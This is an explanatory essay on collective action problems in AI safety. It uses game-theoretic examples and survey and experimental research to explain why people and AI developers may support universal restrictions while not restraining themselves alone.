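# Collective action problems in responding to AI risk: why people support restrictions on others while avoiding restrictions on themselves

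## Why someone can vote for a rule and still not follow it alone

A collective action problem is a situation in which every member of a group would gain if all of them acted, but each does better by not acting. Overfishing and air pollution are textbook cases. Artificial intelligence (AI) poses problems of this kind because some of its dangers would reach far beyond the company or country that caused them. A company that slows its work to make an AI system safer bears the delay itself, while the added safety also benefits its rivals and people who have never heard of it. People, companies and governments in this position can support a restriction on everybody but decline to adopt it alone, which looks inconsistent from outside. The theory that explains this behavior is decades older than today's AI, and ice hockey illustrates it well.

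The economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) begins with a 1969 *Newsweek* report on why hockey players would not choose individually to wear helmets, even after a hockey stick had injured the brain of Teddy Green, a Boston Bruins player. The Chicago star Bobby Hull put it down to vanity. Others feared ridicule, and many believed that a helmet would make them play worse. One player called it foolish to go without a helmet but did so because the others did. If the league made helmets compulsory, he said, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind." Don Awrey said that seeing Green had convinced him to start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that he still did not wear one.

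A 2005 Taipei Times column about Schelling reports that hockey players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret, though Schelling's own article describes no vote. The column gives no figures, so the ballots serve better as an illustration than as evidence. According to the column, a player without a helmet may see and hear a little better, or frighten his opponents more, which raises his team's chance of winning but also his own risk of injury. Once the opponents take off their helmets too, his team loses the advantage and the players still face the extra risk.

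AI differs from the helmet case in who benefits from restraint. A player who wears a helmet protects only himself and gives his opponents no more than a slight advantage. A company that holds back from a dangerous project also gives its rivals an advantage, but it makes the world safer for them too. Economists call this kind of shared benefit a public good.

### Safety as a public good

A public good is something that nobody can be kept from using, and that one person can use without leaving less for others. It need not come from the government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* attributes this definition to two economists, Paul Samuelson, who described the lack of rivalry between users in 1954, and Richard Musgrave, who added the impossibility of exclusion in 1959. Streetlights and national defence have both features, while a grain of rice has neither. A film in a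 cinema is what economists call a club good, because viewers don't use it up but the cinema can turn away people without tickets.

Safety from a shared hazard is a public good. If careful work by AI developers lowers the chance of a worldwide disaster, it does so for everyone, including developers who took no care, and one person's protection doesn't reduce another's. Nobody can sell this protection to some people and withhold it from others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that markets may supply too little safety because a company pays for its safety measures but cannot capture their full benefit.

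This reasoning applies only to hazards that spread. A company can charge customers for a model that does not leak their own files and refuse it to anyone who does not pay, so it has an ordinary business reason to supply one. The philosopher Tim Juvshik (2023), in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, goes further and counts AI itself as a public good. That is harder to accept, because a company can deny people access to its models, but his main point about free riding still holds. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for at least six months. A company that ignored the letter while others obeyed would have gained ground on them and still benefited from whatever safety their pause produced.

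Juvshik calls this free-riding, which means enjoying a public good while leaving the burden of providing it to others. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, the philosopher Garrett Cullity (2025) points out that this burden can take two forms. People may have to give something, such as money or military service, or refrain from something, as when factories limit their pollution. Restraint in AI is the second kind, which Vilfredo Pareto described in 1916 in a passage that Cullity quotes. If everyone refrains, everyone gains. If all but one refrain, the community loses very little, and the person who doesn't refrain gains far more than his own share of that loss.

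### How much safety a group should buy, and why it buys less

The standard answer to how much of a public good a group should have comes from Samuelson (1954), in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure*. The group should keep adding to the good until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals the marginal cost, where "marginal" refers to one more unit:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

One more unit of a public good is worth providing if its benefits to everyone, added together, cover its cost, because it serves everyone at once. For a loaf of bread, only the buyer's benefit counts, because only the buyer eats it.

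Suppose nine AI companies are deciding how many inspectors to hire for a shared testing centre, and each inspector costs 6. The first inspector is worth 2 to each company, or 18 in total. The second is worth 1 to each, or 9, and the third is worth a half to each, or 4.5. Together, the companies should hire two inspectors, because a third would cost more than it is worth. But no company acting alone would hire even the first, because it would pay 6 for something worth only 2 to it.

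Hammond recounts in *The Economist as Social Physician* that Samuelson showed neither markets nor voluntary contributions would provide the right amount of a public good, because people can hide how much they value it and hope that others will pay. "The solution 'exists'; the problem is how to 'find' it," Samuelson wrote. Critics replied that few real goods fit his definition. Stephen Enke pointed to highways, hospitals and police protection, which all serve each user less well when more people use them. Samuelson conceded that he had described an extreme case. Protection from a worldwide disaster is much closer to that extreme than a highway is, because it does not become crowded, so the criticism weakens his argument less here than it weakened the theory of public spending in general.

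Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argued that large groups, left to themselves, provide too little of what their members want in common, or none of it. His later entry on collective action in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* explains this by each member's share of the benefit. If ten identical members have a common interest, each gets a tenth of the benefit of whatever it does for the group; if there are a million members, each gets a millionth. Members of a group of two or three also have a reason to make deals with one another, because everyone is affected when one of them stops contributing. In a very large group nobody notices, and no member has anyone worth making a deal with. Such groups need what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed.

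Olson allowed an exception for a member who wants the good badly enough to provide some of it alone, whatever the others do. The others then have no reason to add anything. Olson called this "the exploitation of the great by the small" and saw it in military alliances, where the members who want the most contribute more than their share. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a great power might take this role in AI safety, for instance by enforcing standards that mainly serve its own interests. They add that great powers acting separately could also drive each other into a race.

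The sociologist Pamela Oliver, in *Paradox of Group Size*, argues that Olson's claim about size clashes with empirical findings, which make sense because a larger group has more resources and more people who might contribute. Olson's figures of a tenth and a millionth also come from dividing a fixed benefit among more people. But a pure public good isn't divided, so a lower risk of disaster is worth as much to each person in a group of a million as in a group of ten. Adding members then leaves each member's reason to contribute as weak as before and makes the group's failure to contribute more wasteful. Olson's point about noticing and bargaining still holds. In that respect a handful of AI companies is a small group, and Olson expected small groups to reach an agreement if they had time to negotiate.

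### Nine developers

In a simple example, nine frontier developers, companies that build the most capable AI models, can each hold back from a dangerous line of work or carry on. A developer that holds back loses 6 in time and business, but each of the nine, including that developer, gains 1 in added safety. If k developers hold back, each of them gets k − 6, and each developer that carries on gets k.

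| Developers holding back (k) | Payoff of each that holds back | Payoff of each that carries on | Total for all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −5 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 21 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 24 |
| 9 | 3 | – | 27 |

Each additional developer that holds back adds 6 in losses and 9 in benefits, so the net benefit rises by 3 each time. By Samuelson's test, all nine should hold back.

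Now take the position of a single developer, and let m be the number of others that hold back. If it joins them it gets (m + 1) − 6, which is m − 5. If it carries on it gets m. Carrying on is better by 5 whether m is zero, eight or anything between. Four outcomes matter most, and each developer ranks them in the same order:

1. only the others hold back: 8
2. all hold back: 3
3. none hold back: 0
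4. only this developer holds back: −5

Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Real AI competition may instead be an assurance game, a more hopeful structure in which each side wants to cooperate if the other does. Schelling's article describes the prisoner's dilemma with many players and identifies the smallest number who can profit from holding back together even if everyone else carries on. Here that number is seven. If seven developers hold back, they get 1 each, compared with 0 if nobody does. The two that don't hold back get 7 each, so the seven have good reason to be, in Schelling's word, "resentful" of them.

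### A vote is a different choice

Suppose the nine developers vote on a rule that would require all of them to hold back, and the rule needs five votes to pass. A developer's vote matters only when exactly four of the others vote yes, and then voting yes raises its payoff from 0 to 3. Voting yes therefore never leaves a developer worse off, while holding back alone always lowers its payoff by 5.

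If one of the nine companies decides to hold back alone, the other eight carry on as before, whereas a vote that passes a rule changes the conduct of all nine. A shopper may likewise buy a cheap, polluting product and still vote to ban it, because avoiding it would change only what their own household uses, while the vote helps decide what every household uses.

The result does not depend on the particular numbers. Let b be the benefit that one developer's restraint gives to each of the n developers, and c what a developer loses by holding back. A rule for everyone leaves each developer better off if nb is greater than c. Holding back alone leaves a developer better off only if b is greater than c. So when b is between c/n and c, a self-interested developer will vote for the rule but not follow it alone. With nine developers and c equal to 6, this happens whenever b is between two-thirds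 and 6.

Someone can believe that the danger of the work is enormous and also that stopping alone would hardly reduce it, because b, the effect of one developer's restraint, can be small even when the hazard is very large. This also answers the common challenge that anyone who truly thought the work dangerous would stop.

The argument depends on the rule binding everyone once it passes, including those who voted no. If a developer can escape the rule by refusing to sign it, signing is a decision about the developer's own conduct rather than a vote in this sense, and the comparison is again between m − 5 and m.

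Economists have often inferred people's values from their purchases and other individual choices, using the theory of revealed preference. The Taipei Times column uses the example of the hockey players to challenge this approach. If a worker takes a risky job at $1,000 over a safer one at $900, the theory implies that the extra safety is worth less than $100 to the worker. But the worker may want the money to keep up with other families, for example in bidding for houses near good schools, and when everyone takes the risky job, nobody gets ahead. The same worker might gladly support a safety rule for all workplaces. The column suggests that the rules people support may be better evidence of what they value than their individual choices are. That seems right where rewards depend on rank or on what others do, but individual choices are still the best guide to what people will do when there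 is no rule.

### Conditional support, self-exemption and defection

A developer that calls for a rule on everyone while continuing its own work may be accused of hypocrisy. The ranking helps show when that accusation is fair, because it distinguishes three kinds of conduct that are easy to confuse.

Conditional support is willingness to be bound by a rule if enough others are bound too. A developer that supports a rule conditionally backs it because it prefers 3 to 0. Until the rule exists, the developer carries on because it prefers not to give up 5 for nothing. Both preferences come from the same ranking, so its beliefs and values don't have to change between voting for the rule and carrying on without it. It applies the same standard to itself as to everyone else, which is to hold back when the others do.

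Self-exemption is seeking or supporting a restriction that binds others but not oneself. A developer that lobbies for a rule covering only the other eight is seeking the highest payoff in the ranking, 8, which would leave the others with 2 each. All nine developers would like that position, but if all of them were exempt, none would hold back and each would get 0.

Defection means breaking a restriction one has accepted while others keep it. A secret defector gets 8 and leaves the others with 2, the same payoffs as when a developer has an exemption. But an exemption is written into the rule, so the others can see it and vote it down, whereas a secret defector lets them hold back while they believe it is doing the same.

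Cullity's account of why free-riding is wrong applies to the last two kinds but not the first. On the usual view, as he reports it, free-riding is unfair because the free rider takes a privilege that depends on others not taking it. A developer that carries on while all the others carry on takes no such privilege, because nobody has produced any safety for it to enjoy. Cullity calls this a free rider problem without any free-riding. H. L. A. Hart's 1955 principle, which Cullity also discusses, similarly applies only once some people have submitted to the rules of a joint enterprise. Those people then have a right to similar submission from those who benefited.

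A developer is still open to the charge if it tells others they ought to stop now, with or without a rule, and does not stop itself, because it has claimed that the duty applies whether or not others stop. The ranking also puts 8 above 3 for everyone, including conditional supporters, so someone who votes sincerely for a universal rule may still ask for an exemption if one is offered. The example shows that supporting a rule is compatible with carrying on without it. It cannot show whether a particular company is sincere, because before any rule exists, the conditional supporter, the seeker of exemptions and the future defector all carry on. Their behavior differs only when somebody drafts a rule that covers them, and again when the rule takes effect.

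### What the example leaves out

The example treats all nine developers as identical, but real developers differ. Suppose one is far ahead of the rest and would lose 10 by holding back. Under a rule for all nine, it would gain 9 in safety and end at −1, so it would vote no or demand compensation. Schelling worked through a similar case, in which some people give up more than others by joining. In his diagram, the 30 percent or so of the population who give up the least could form a coalition that leaves its members better off. Such a coalition could include up to 90 percent of the population, but the last 10 percent would lose by joining, whatever the rest did.

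The cost of 6 also stays the same however many developers hold back, which keeps the example simple but is probably wrong. Schelling gives two examples of how such a cost might change. If some whalers limit their catch, those outside the agreement catch more, so the temptation to stay out grows as more whalers join. If ship-owners split the cost of a lighthouse, each new member makes joining cheaper for the next. AI could resemble either case. Customers might move to the one company that keeps developing, or a company might lose much less by waiting once its main rivals are waiting too.

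A rule can change the payoffs of an action just by requiring it. Schelling observed that a hockey player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Similarly, a company that delays a product on its own may have to justify the delay to investors in a way it would not if the law had delayed its competitors' products too.

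In the example, everyone knows that each developer's restraint is worth 1 to every developer, and everyone can see who is holding back. In practice, people disagree about how large the danger is and how much restraint would reduce it. A developer that thinks each developer's restraint is worth only one half expects to gain 4.5 and lose 6 under a universal rule, so it will vote against the rule. It is no more selfish than a developer that votes in favour, because the two only disagree about how much restraint helps. A developer that cannot check on its rivals also does not know whether a rule would leave it with a net gain of 3 because everyone complies, or a net loss of 5 because it alone does.

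Finally, the example assumes that developers care only about themselves. A developer that holds back alone loses 5, while the other eight gain a total of 8. It would therefore hold back without a rule if it gave each rival's gain more than five-eighths as much weight as its own. A much smaller weight would be enough if it also counted the benefit to everyone outside the industry, which the table leaves out. Cullity expects most people to have some concern for others and to want their good opinion, though he notes that in experiments these motives weaken as groups grow. Many people also hate contributing while others free-ride, and some will refuse for that reason even when contributing would leave them better off.

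## What surveys and experiments show about rules for oneself and for others

In the nine-developer example, every developer votes for a universal rule because each gains from it. Real people may misjudge their gains or care about other things, so this prediction needs testing. Some of the most direct evidence comes from research on self-driving cars, because researchers have asked people what such a car should do, which car they would buy and what the law should require.

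A person who wants more restraint from others than from themselves may be following their material interest, since only their own restraint requires them to give anything up. They may also flatter themselves that they already behave well and only other people need a rule. Or they may be conditional supporters, who would accept restraint but not before others do.

A person can have several of these motives at once, but the motives lead to different votes on a universal rule. A conditional supporter votes for it. Someone following material interest votes for it only if they gain more from it than they lose. Someone who thinks that only others misbehave may see the rule as a needless burden and prefer a measure aimed at everyone else.

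### Cars that would sacrifice their own passengers

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys run between June and November 2015. The participants were US residents recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and each received 25 cents. In the basic scenario, a self-driving car is about to run over several pedestrians and can save them only by swerving and killing its passenger.

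In the first survey, 76 percent of 182 people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They placed the most moral way to program a car on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), and the median answer was 85. They were less sure that cars would work this way. The second survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23 percent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of lives saved.

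In the third survey, respondents imagined a family member in the car as well. They still rated the sacrifice as more moral than not, but few wanted to buy a car programmed to make that sacrifice. In the fourth, respondents divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car, once by how moral each was, once by how comfortable they were with other people's cars being programmed that way, and once by how likely they were to buy such a car. The table gives the median answers, along with the sixth survey's medians for buying.

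| Survey | What people rated | Median (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Third (259 people) | Buying a car that protects its passengers | 50 |
| Third | Buying a car that minimises deaths | 19 |
| Fourth (267 people) | How moral it is for a car to kill its passenger to save ten | 50 |
| Fourth | Other people having such a car | 50 |
| Fourth | Buying such a car | 33 |
| Sixth (393 people) | Buying a car if no law requires the sacrifice | 59 |
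| Sixth | Buying a car if a law requires it | 21 |

People gave the self-sacrificing car as many points for being moral as for being a car they wanted others to have, but far fewer for being a car they would buy themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues call this the classic sign of a social dilemma, in which everyone is tempted to free-ride. They note that governments often solve such dilemmas by regulation, so they also asked people about regulation.

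In the fifth survey, of 376 people, average agreement with a law enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint in every scenario. Agreement was highest for a self-driving car that could save ten people, but the average was still between 33 and 46 out of 100. In the sixth survey, respondents who imagined riding alone rated government regulation between 36 and 48 on average, and those who imagined riding with a relative or their own child were no more supportive.

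### Why a law was less popular than the conduct it would require

The respondents rejected this law, which would have put everyone else in a car that spares pedestrians but would have covered their own cars too. A desire to restrict others should have led them to support it. The hockey players in Schelling's story, by contrast, welcome a helmet rule that covers them along with everyone else. The car surveys therefore support the claim that people enjoy other people's restraint while avoiding restraint themselves, but they count against the claim that people in this position will vote for a rule on everybody.

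Self-interest doesn't obviously explain the result. Suppose an accident involves one passenger and ten pedestrians, and a person is equally likely to be any of the eleven. Their probability of dying is 10/11 if cars protect their passengers and 1/11 if cars minimise deaths. Somebody who walks as much as they ride should therefore vote for a law requiring cars to minimise deaths, even on purely selfish grounds.

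The respondents may not have thought about it that way, because in the sixth survey Bonnefon and colleagues asked them to imagine themselves in the car. A passenger has nothing to gain from the law in the accident described. People may also object to the state ordering anyone's death, however many lives it saves. The fifth survey gives this reading some support. Respondents thought the sacrifice about equally moral whether a human driver or a computer made it, but they were even less willing to have the law force it on human drivers than on computers.

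People could also have avoided the law by continuing to drive ordinary cars, since it would have applied only to self-driving ones. The fall from 59 to 21 in the likelihood of buying a self-driving car suggests that many would have done so. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that such a law might cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying the switch to cars that crash less often.

None of these surveys let respondents support a law that covered other people's cars but not their own, so the answers can't be used to distinguish people who wanted an exemption from people who wanted no law at all. The questions were also about hypothetical cars, and respondents had nothing at stake.

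### Later studies of the same dilemma

Later work has mostly confirmed that what people want for themselves differs from what they want in general. Gill (2021), in *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, asked a broad US sample and undergraduates whether an autonomous vehicle should protect its passengers or pedestrians, and randomly varied whether the question concerned cars in general or a car for the respondent's own use. People chose to protect the passengers significantly more often when the car was for their own use, even if they were only renting it.

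Gill also tested ways to close the gap. Some participants read that most people in similar research had chosen to protect pedestrians or to give nobody priority. Others had a car that gave nobody priority by default, or learned that their choice would be visible to other people. None of these interventions made a difference. If people were only reluctant to act first, hearing about other people's choices should have made them more willing, so this result is evidence against conditional support. It is weak evidence, though, because a sentence about a past survey gives little assurance about what other people's cars will do.

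The quarter of participants keenest to buy a self-driving car showed no gap. They wanted passengers protected in everyone's car, including their own. Gill correctly describes their preferences as more self-serving than other people's, but they were not asking others to accept a restraint they rejected for themselves. They would probably be the first people affected by a law like the one in the 2015 surveys, and they have a straightforward reason to oppose it.

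*Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) reports experiments in Germany that randomly assigned people to answer as a passenger, a pedestrian or an uninvolved observer. In the first experiment, with 325 people, pedestrians were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, followed by observers and then passengers. A person's position alone shifted their view of what the car should do, which points to material interest. But when the sacrifice would save many lives, most people accepted it even as the passenger, and indirect questioning gave no sign that they were only trying to look good.

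In a Czech survey, people answered much the same whether they were choosing as a passenger or setting a rule for everyone. Zackova and Romportl (2018), in *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption*, described a self-driving car that could save either its one passenger or one pedestrian. They asked some respondents to imagine sitting in the car and others to imagine voting in a referendum on how all such cars should behave. Of those in the car, 73.3 percent would have let the pedestrian die, compared with 79.7 percent of the voters, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But sacrificing the passenger would have saved no lives overall, and most of the Americans surveyed in 2015 had also rejected the sacrifice in that case. The Czech result shows that self-interest does not always distort a choice, but it is little guide to how people respond to rules that require them to give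 something up for a larger benefit to others.

### Choosing a rule before knowing where one will stand

A passenger and a pedestrian disagree partly because each knows their own role. In the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" thought experiment, people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in it, so they cannot tailor the rules to suit themselves.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with a total of 2,508 participants. Each participant played a game in a group of four that harvested trees for rewards. The other three members were computer programs, though in most of the studies the participants believed they were human. Some positions in the group came with many trees and others with few. The participant chose a rule for the group's AI assistant, either to help the worst-off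 members or to maximize the group's harvest by helping those who already had the most trees. Some participants chose before learning their position, and others chose afterwards.

Participants who chose behind the veil more often chose the rule that favoured the worst-off. In the first study, their odds of choosing it were 9.3 times as high as those of participants who knew their position, and in the next three studies between 2.2 and 4.5 times as high. The effect persisted in the fourth study even though participants knew they were playing with programs. In the fifth, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the rules with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the difference was no longer statistically significant. People may need to have a rule's fairness pointed out before it affects their choice.

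The researchers then moved participants to new positions and asked whether they would choose the same rule again. In the second study, among people whose rule had helped them before but would now leave them out, 66 percent of those who had chosen to help the worst-off behind the veil kept their rule, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position from the start.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to tracking how a person's view of a rule changes when it begins to work against them. Most people who had picked a rule knowing that it would help them dropped it when it stopped doing so, which is evidence that material interest affects support for rules. The experiment also suggests that people can accept a rule against their own interest if they chose it for another reason. The comparison is imperfect, because many of those who chose to help the worst-off while knowing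 their own position were badly off themselves, so selfish motives were probably more common among them from the start. Another limitation is that the rule decided who would get help, rather than forbidding anything.

In four of the five studies, participants behind the veil mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choices than those who knew their position. In the first study, such mentions accounted for about half of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 percent. Participants gave these explanations after choosing, and may have made their motives sound better than they were. In real AI policy, people mostly know their position. A company knows whether it is ahead of its rivals, and a worker usually has some idea of which tasks a machine might take over.

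### Thinking that other people are the problem

Psychologists who study moral hypocrisy have found that people judge their own wrongdoing more leniently than the same acts by others. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) reviews this research and tests whether AI gives people a new way to do this. In the first of its three studies, 391 Americans read about a self-driving Tesla that hit a pedestrian after its owner had chosen an aggressive driving mode. In some versions the owner was the participant, and in others it was a stranger called Alex.

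Readers gave themselves an average rating of −32.6 and Alex −36, on a scale from −50 (the harshest judgment) to 50 (the most favourable). They also attributed more of a mind to the car when they were its owner. The difference in judgment is small, and the harm was hypothetical. In the third study, people were similarly lenient towards members of their own group.

The double standard is larger for writing with ChatGPT. *Acceptability lies in the eye of the beholder* (Celiktutan, Klesse and Tuk, 2024) reports nine studies with 4,498 participants on tasks such as job applications and student assignments. Some participants wrote something with ChatGPT or imagined doing so, while others considered somebody else's work on the same task. The Rotterdam School of Management (2024) reports that people credited themselves with about 54 percent of what they produced with ChatGPT, but credited others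 with only about 38 percent. They believed that they used the tool mainly for inspiration and that others used it to avoid doing the work, so they considered its use more acceptable for themselves than for others.

Someone who thinks this way could sincerely support a ban on letting AI do one's work without expecting to change their own habits. They would be exempting themselves without intending to cheat, because they would see no conflict between the rule and what they do. But Celiktutan and colleagues measured credit and acceptability, and a person can disapprove of something without wanting a rule against it.

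People sometimes judge themselves more strictly than they judge others. Zoe Purcell and colleagues studied tools that polish a person's messages, voice or appearance on video. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) reports that their participants found such tools slightly more acceptable for others than for themselves. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the likelihood of others using the tools at 71 and their own at 40. The data date from 2021 and 2022, before most people had used anything like ChatGPT, which may partly explain why the results differ from those of other studies.

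If flattering beliefs about themselves led people to want others regulated, those with the highest opinion of themselves should support regulation most. Media research has long suggested something similar, often linking support for restrictions to the third-person effect, which is people's tendency to think that media influence others more than themselves. Chung and Wihbey (2024), in *Social media regulation, third-person effect, and public views*, found in four countries that how much people thought social media influenced others, and how much they thought it influenced them, both helped predict whether they supported regulating the platforms.

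*I see a double-edged sword* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,004 Americans, who tended to believe that they could use ChatGPT more critically, ethically and efficiently than other people. The further people rated themselves above others, the less they supported government regulation, contrary to the simple prediction. The gap between how they rated themselves and others depended on how much they thought they knew about ChatGPT, not on how much they actually knew.

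The same people were more in favour of teaching the public to use ChatGPT well. One explanation is that confident users wanted something done about others but not themselves. A law would restrict everybody, while lessons place the burden on people who lack the skill. But people who feel at home with ChatGPT may simply think it less dangerous, and a correlation in a single survey cannot show which explanation is right. The gap is also the difference between how people rate themselves and how they rate others, so a large one may come from a high opinion of oneself or a low opinion of everyone else.

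### Fear for one's own job

Self-interest should be easiest to see where people's jobs are at risk. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) gave some people news about how technology would affect routine jobs, others news about how it would affect white-collar jobs, and a comparison group something unrelated. They expected the news to raise support for regulation, especially among people whose kind of job it described. The average effect was modest, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly and in the way self-interest predicts, perhaps because they could see what the news meant for them.

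Other studies have found little sign that people's views on AI policy reflect their own job interests. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found no significant link between occupation and support for regulating AI. Support was higher among people who saw AI as risky and among those who knew more about it. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had a group of British adults try generative AI in an experiment with 1,041 participants. Trying it improved people's opinion of the technology and did not make them feel that their own jobs were in more danger, yet it increased their support for social policy. The researchers concluded that concern for society outweighed self-interest.

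These findings weaken the idea that people support AI regulation mainly to protect their own pay, but they do not show whether people resist rules that would burden them. A rule that stops employers from replacing clerks restricts employers and requires very little of the clerks themselves. A clerk could therefore support it out of material interest, a wish to restrict others, or both.

### What daily users tell pollsters

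People who use AI every day have more to lose from restrictions on it, so their opinions are a slightly better test. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026 on whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Among heavy users, 63 percent answered "too little", compared with 70 percent of light users and 71 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month. Heavy users included people who used AI many times as well as those who used it almost every day. With groups of this size, the eight-point difference between heavy users and non-users could be due to chance. Only 6 percent of heavy users thought the government had done too much, a smaller share than among non-users.

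Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a larger survey from the same summer, found that 59 percent of 5,154 adults wanted strict regulation of AI because of its possible risks, while 25 percent preferred minimal regulation to encourage innovation. Its results on worry were similar to the smaller survey's, with half of all respondents and 48 percent of daily users worried about AI. Daily users may also overrate their knowledge of AI. Although 82 percent of them said they understood the basics of how it works, on average they correctly judged only 49 percent of a set of statements about it, compared with 48 percent for all respondents.

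Heavy users may still differ from the wider public over who should regulate AI. The Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll that asked people whether they trusted the head of an AI company or their member of Congress more on AI regulation. Among people who used AI several times a day, 44 percent chose the company head and 34 percent the member of Congress. Among the public as a whole, 34 percent chose the member of Congress and 26 percent the company head, and the rest were unsure. Users who want regulation but trust the companies to shape it may want fairly light rules.

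Doubts about the regulator can also reduce support for a law among people who want its results. The Next Web (2026) reports that in the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence that their government could regulate AI effectively. Someone with that doubt might vote against a rule they would gladly obey if it worked, and a developer that expected its rivals to escape enforcement might vote no for the same reason.

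Most of these questions mention no drawbacks. An exception is a September 2025 Gallup question quoted in the *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for regulation. In that poll, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Slower development is a real drawback, but everyone would share it, and most respondents would hardly notice their part.

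The polls also rarely specify whom the rules would restrict. Someone who uses a chatbot every day and wants AI regulated is probably thinking of the companies that make it, and might answer differently if the rule limited their own use. The polls show that some people with something to lose from regulation still want it, but they are only weak evidence of conditional support.

One question in the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey concerned a more personal burden, having new data centres in the respondent's own area. Among heavy users of AI, 60 percent were opposed, nearly as many as the 64 percent of non-users. Because the question covered only the respondent's own area, the results don't show whether these heavy users want the benefits of AI with the data centres built near other people, or want no new data centres anywhere.

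The same may be true of whole countries. In the seven-country study, Lundgren and Tallberg had people compare imaginary regulations that differed in their aims, who enforced them and whether they were national or international. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, Americans had no clear preference, and people in China preferred national rules. International rules on AI would probably restrict the United States and China most, so these results are what we would expect if people followed their material interests, although general attitudes towards foreign institutions could also produce them.

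### The experiment that would separate the explanations

Few studies ask the same person about a binding rule both with and without an exemption for that person. Without that comparison, researchers have to infer a wish for exemption from people's purchases, their judgments of others or their circumstances, each of which could have other causes.

A direct test could use groups of nine people doing paid work with an AI tool. Using the tool would raise a person's own pay but reduce everyone's share of a common fund, in amounts that match the nine-developer example. Each participant would first decide whether to give up the tool if there were no rule. They would then vote separately on a rule for all nine, a rule exempting only themselves, and a rule exempting only one other member. The experimenters would carry out one of these decisions, chosen at random, so that any answer might cost the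 participant money.

Participants should choose between versions of the rule as well as vote yes or no on each. Yes-or-no votes alone would not be enough, because with the payoffs in the example, a selfish person would vote for all three rules, since each leaves them better off than no rule. Someone who prefers the rule for everyone to their own exemption accepts 3 instead of 8 for equal treatment, which neither material interest nor a flattering belief would explain.

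People may prefer their own exemption because they are greedy or because they trust themselves to behave well. To distinguish these motives, the experimenters could refund any money participants lost by obeying the rule. Selfish participants should then lose interest in an exemption, since it would no longer save them money, while those who think they use the tool harmlessly should still consider the rule pointless in their case. Some participants could also be tested on how well they use the tool and told their score before voting again. If low scorers then became more willing to accept the rule, that would show that a mistaken belief about themselves had kept them from supporting it.

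To test for conditional support, the experiment would also need to vary how many other people the rule restricts. Each participant would say whether they would accept a restriction if it also applied to two others, to five or to all eight, with the others' conduct already settled. A selfish person would refuse every time, because accepting always costs them 5, whereas a conditional supporter would refuse when the rule covered few others and agree when it covered most or all. An organisation could ask its members the same questions before adopting a real rule, such as the one on AI use at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Its members would know more about their own work than strangers in a laboratory do, and would have more to lose from the answer.

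## How binding votes, reciprocity and penalties change behaviour

Economists have already run something close to the last of these tests, with money in place of AI tools. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. A student could keep a token or put it into a common project, which paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group:

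payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions)

If all four students contribute everything, they get 32 each, and if nobody contributes, they each keep their 20. But each token a student contributes returns only 0.4 to that student. In the notation of the nine-developer example, b is 0.4, c is 1 and n is 4, so b lies between c/n and c. A selfish student would therefore vote for compulsory contributions but make none voluntarily.

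Each student chose an amount to contribute and also filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. The researchers then picked one member of each group at random and took that person's contribution from the table, while the other three contributed the amounts they had chosen outright. Any line of the table could therefore cost the student real money, and it applied only once the others' contributions were fixed. A purely selfish student would write zero on all 21 lines.

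Thirteen students, about 30 percent, did that. Twenty-two, or half, gave more when the others gave more. Six gave more as the others' contributions rose to about 10 tokens, then less as they rose further. Three fitted none of these patterns. The students played once and anonymously, so those who matched the others' generosity could not have been building a reputation.

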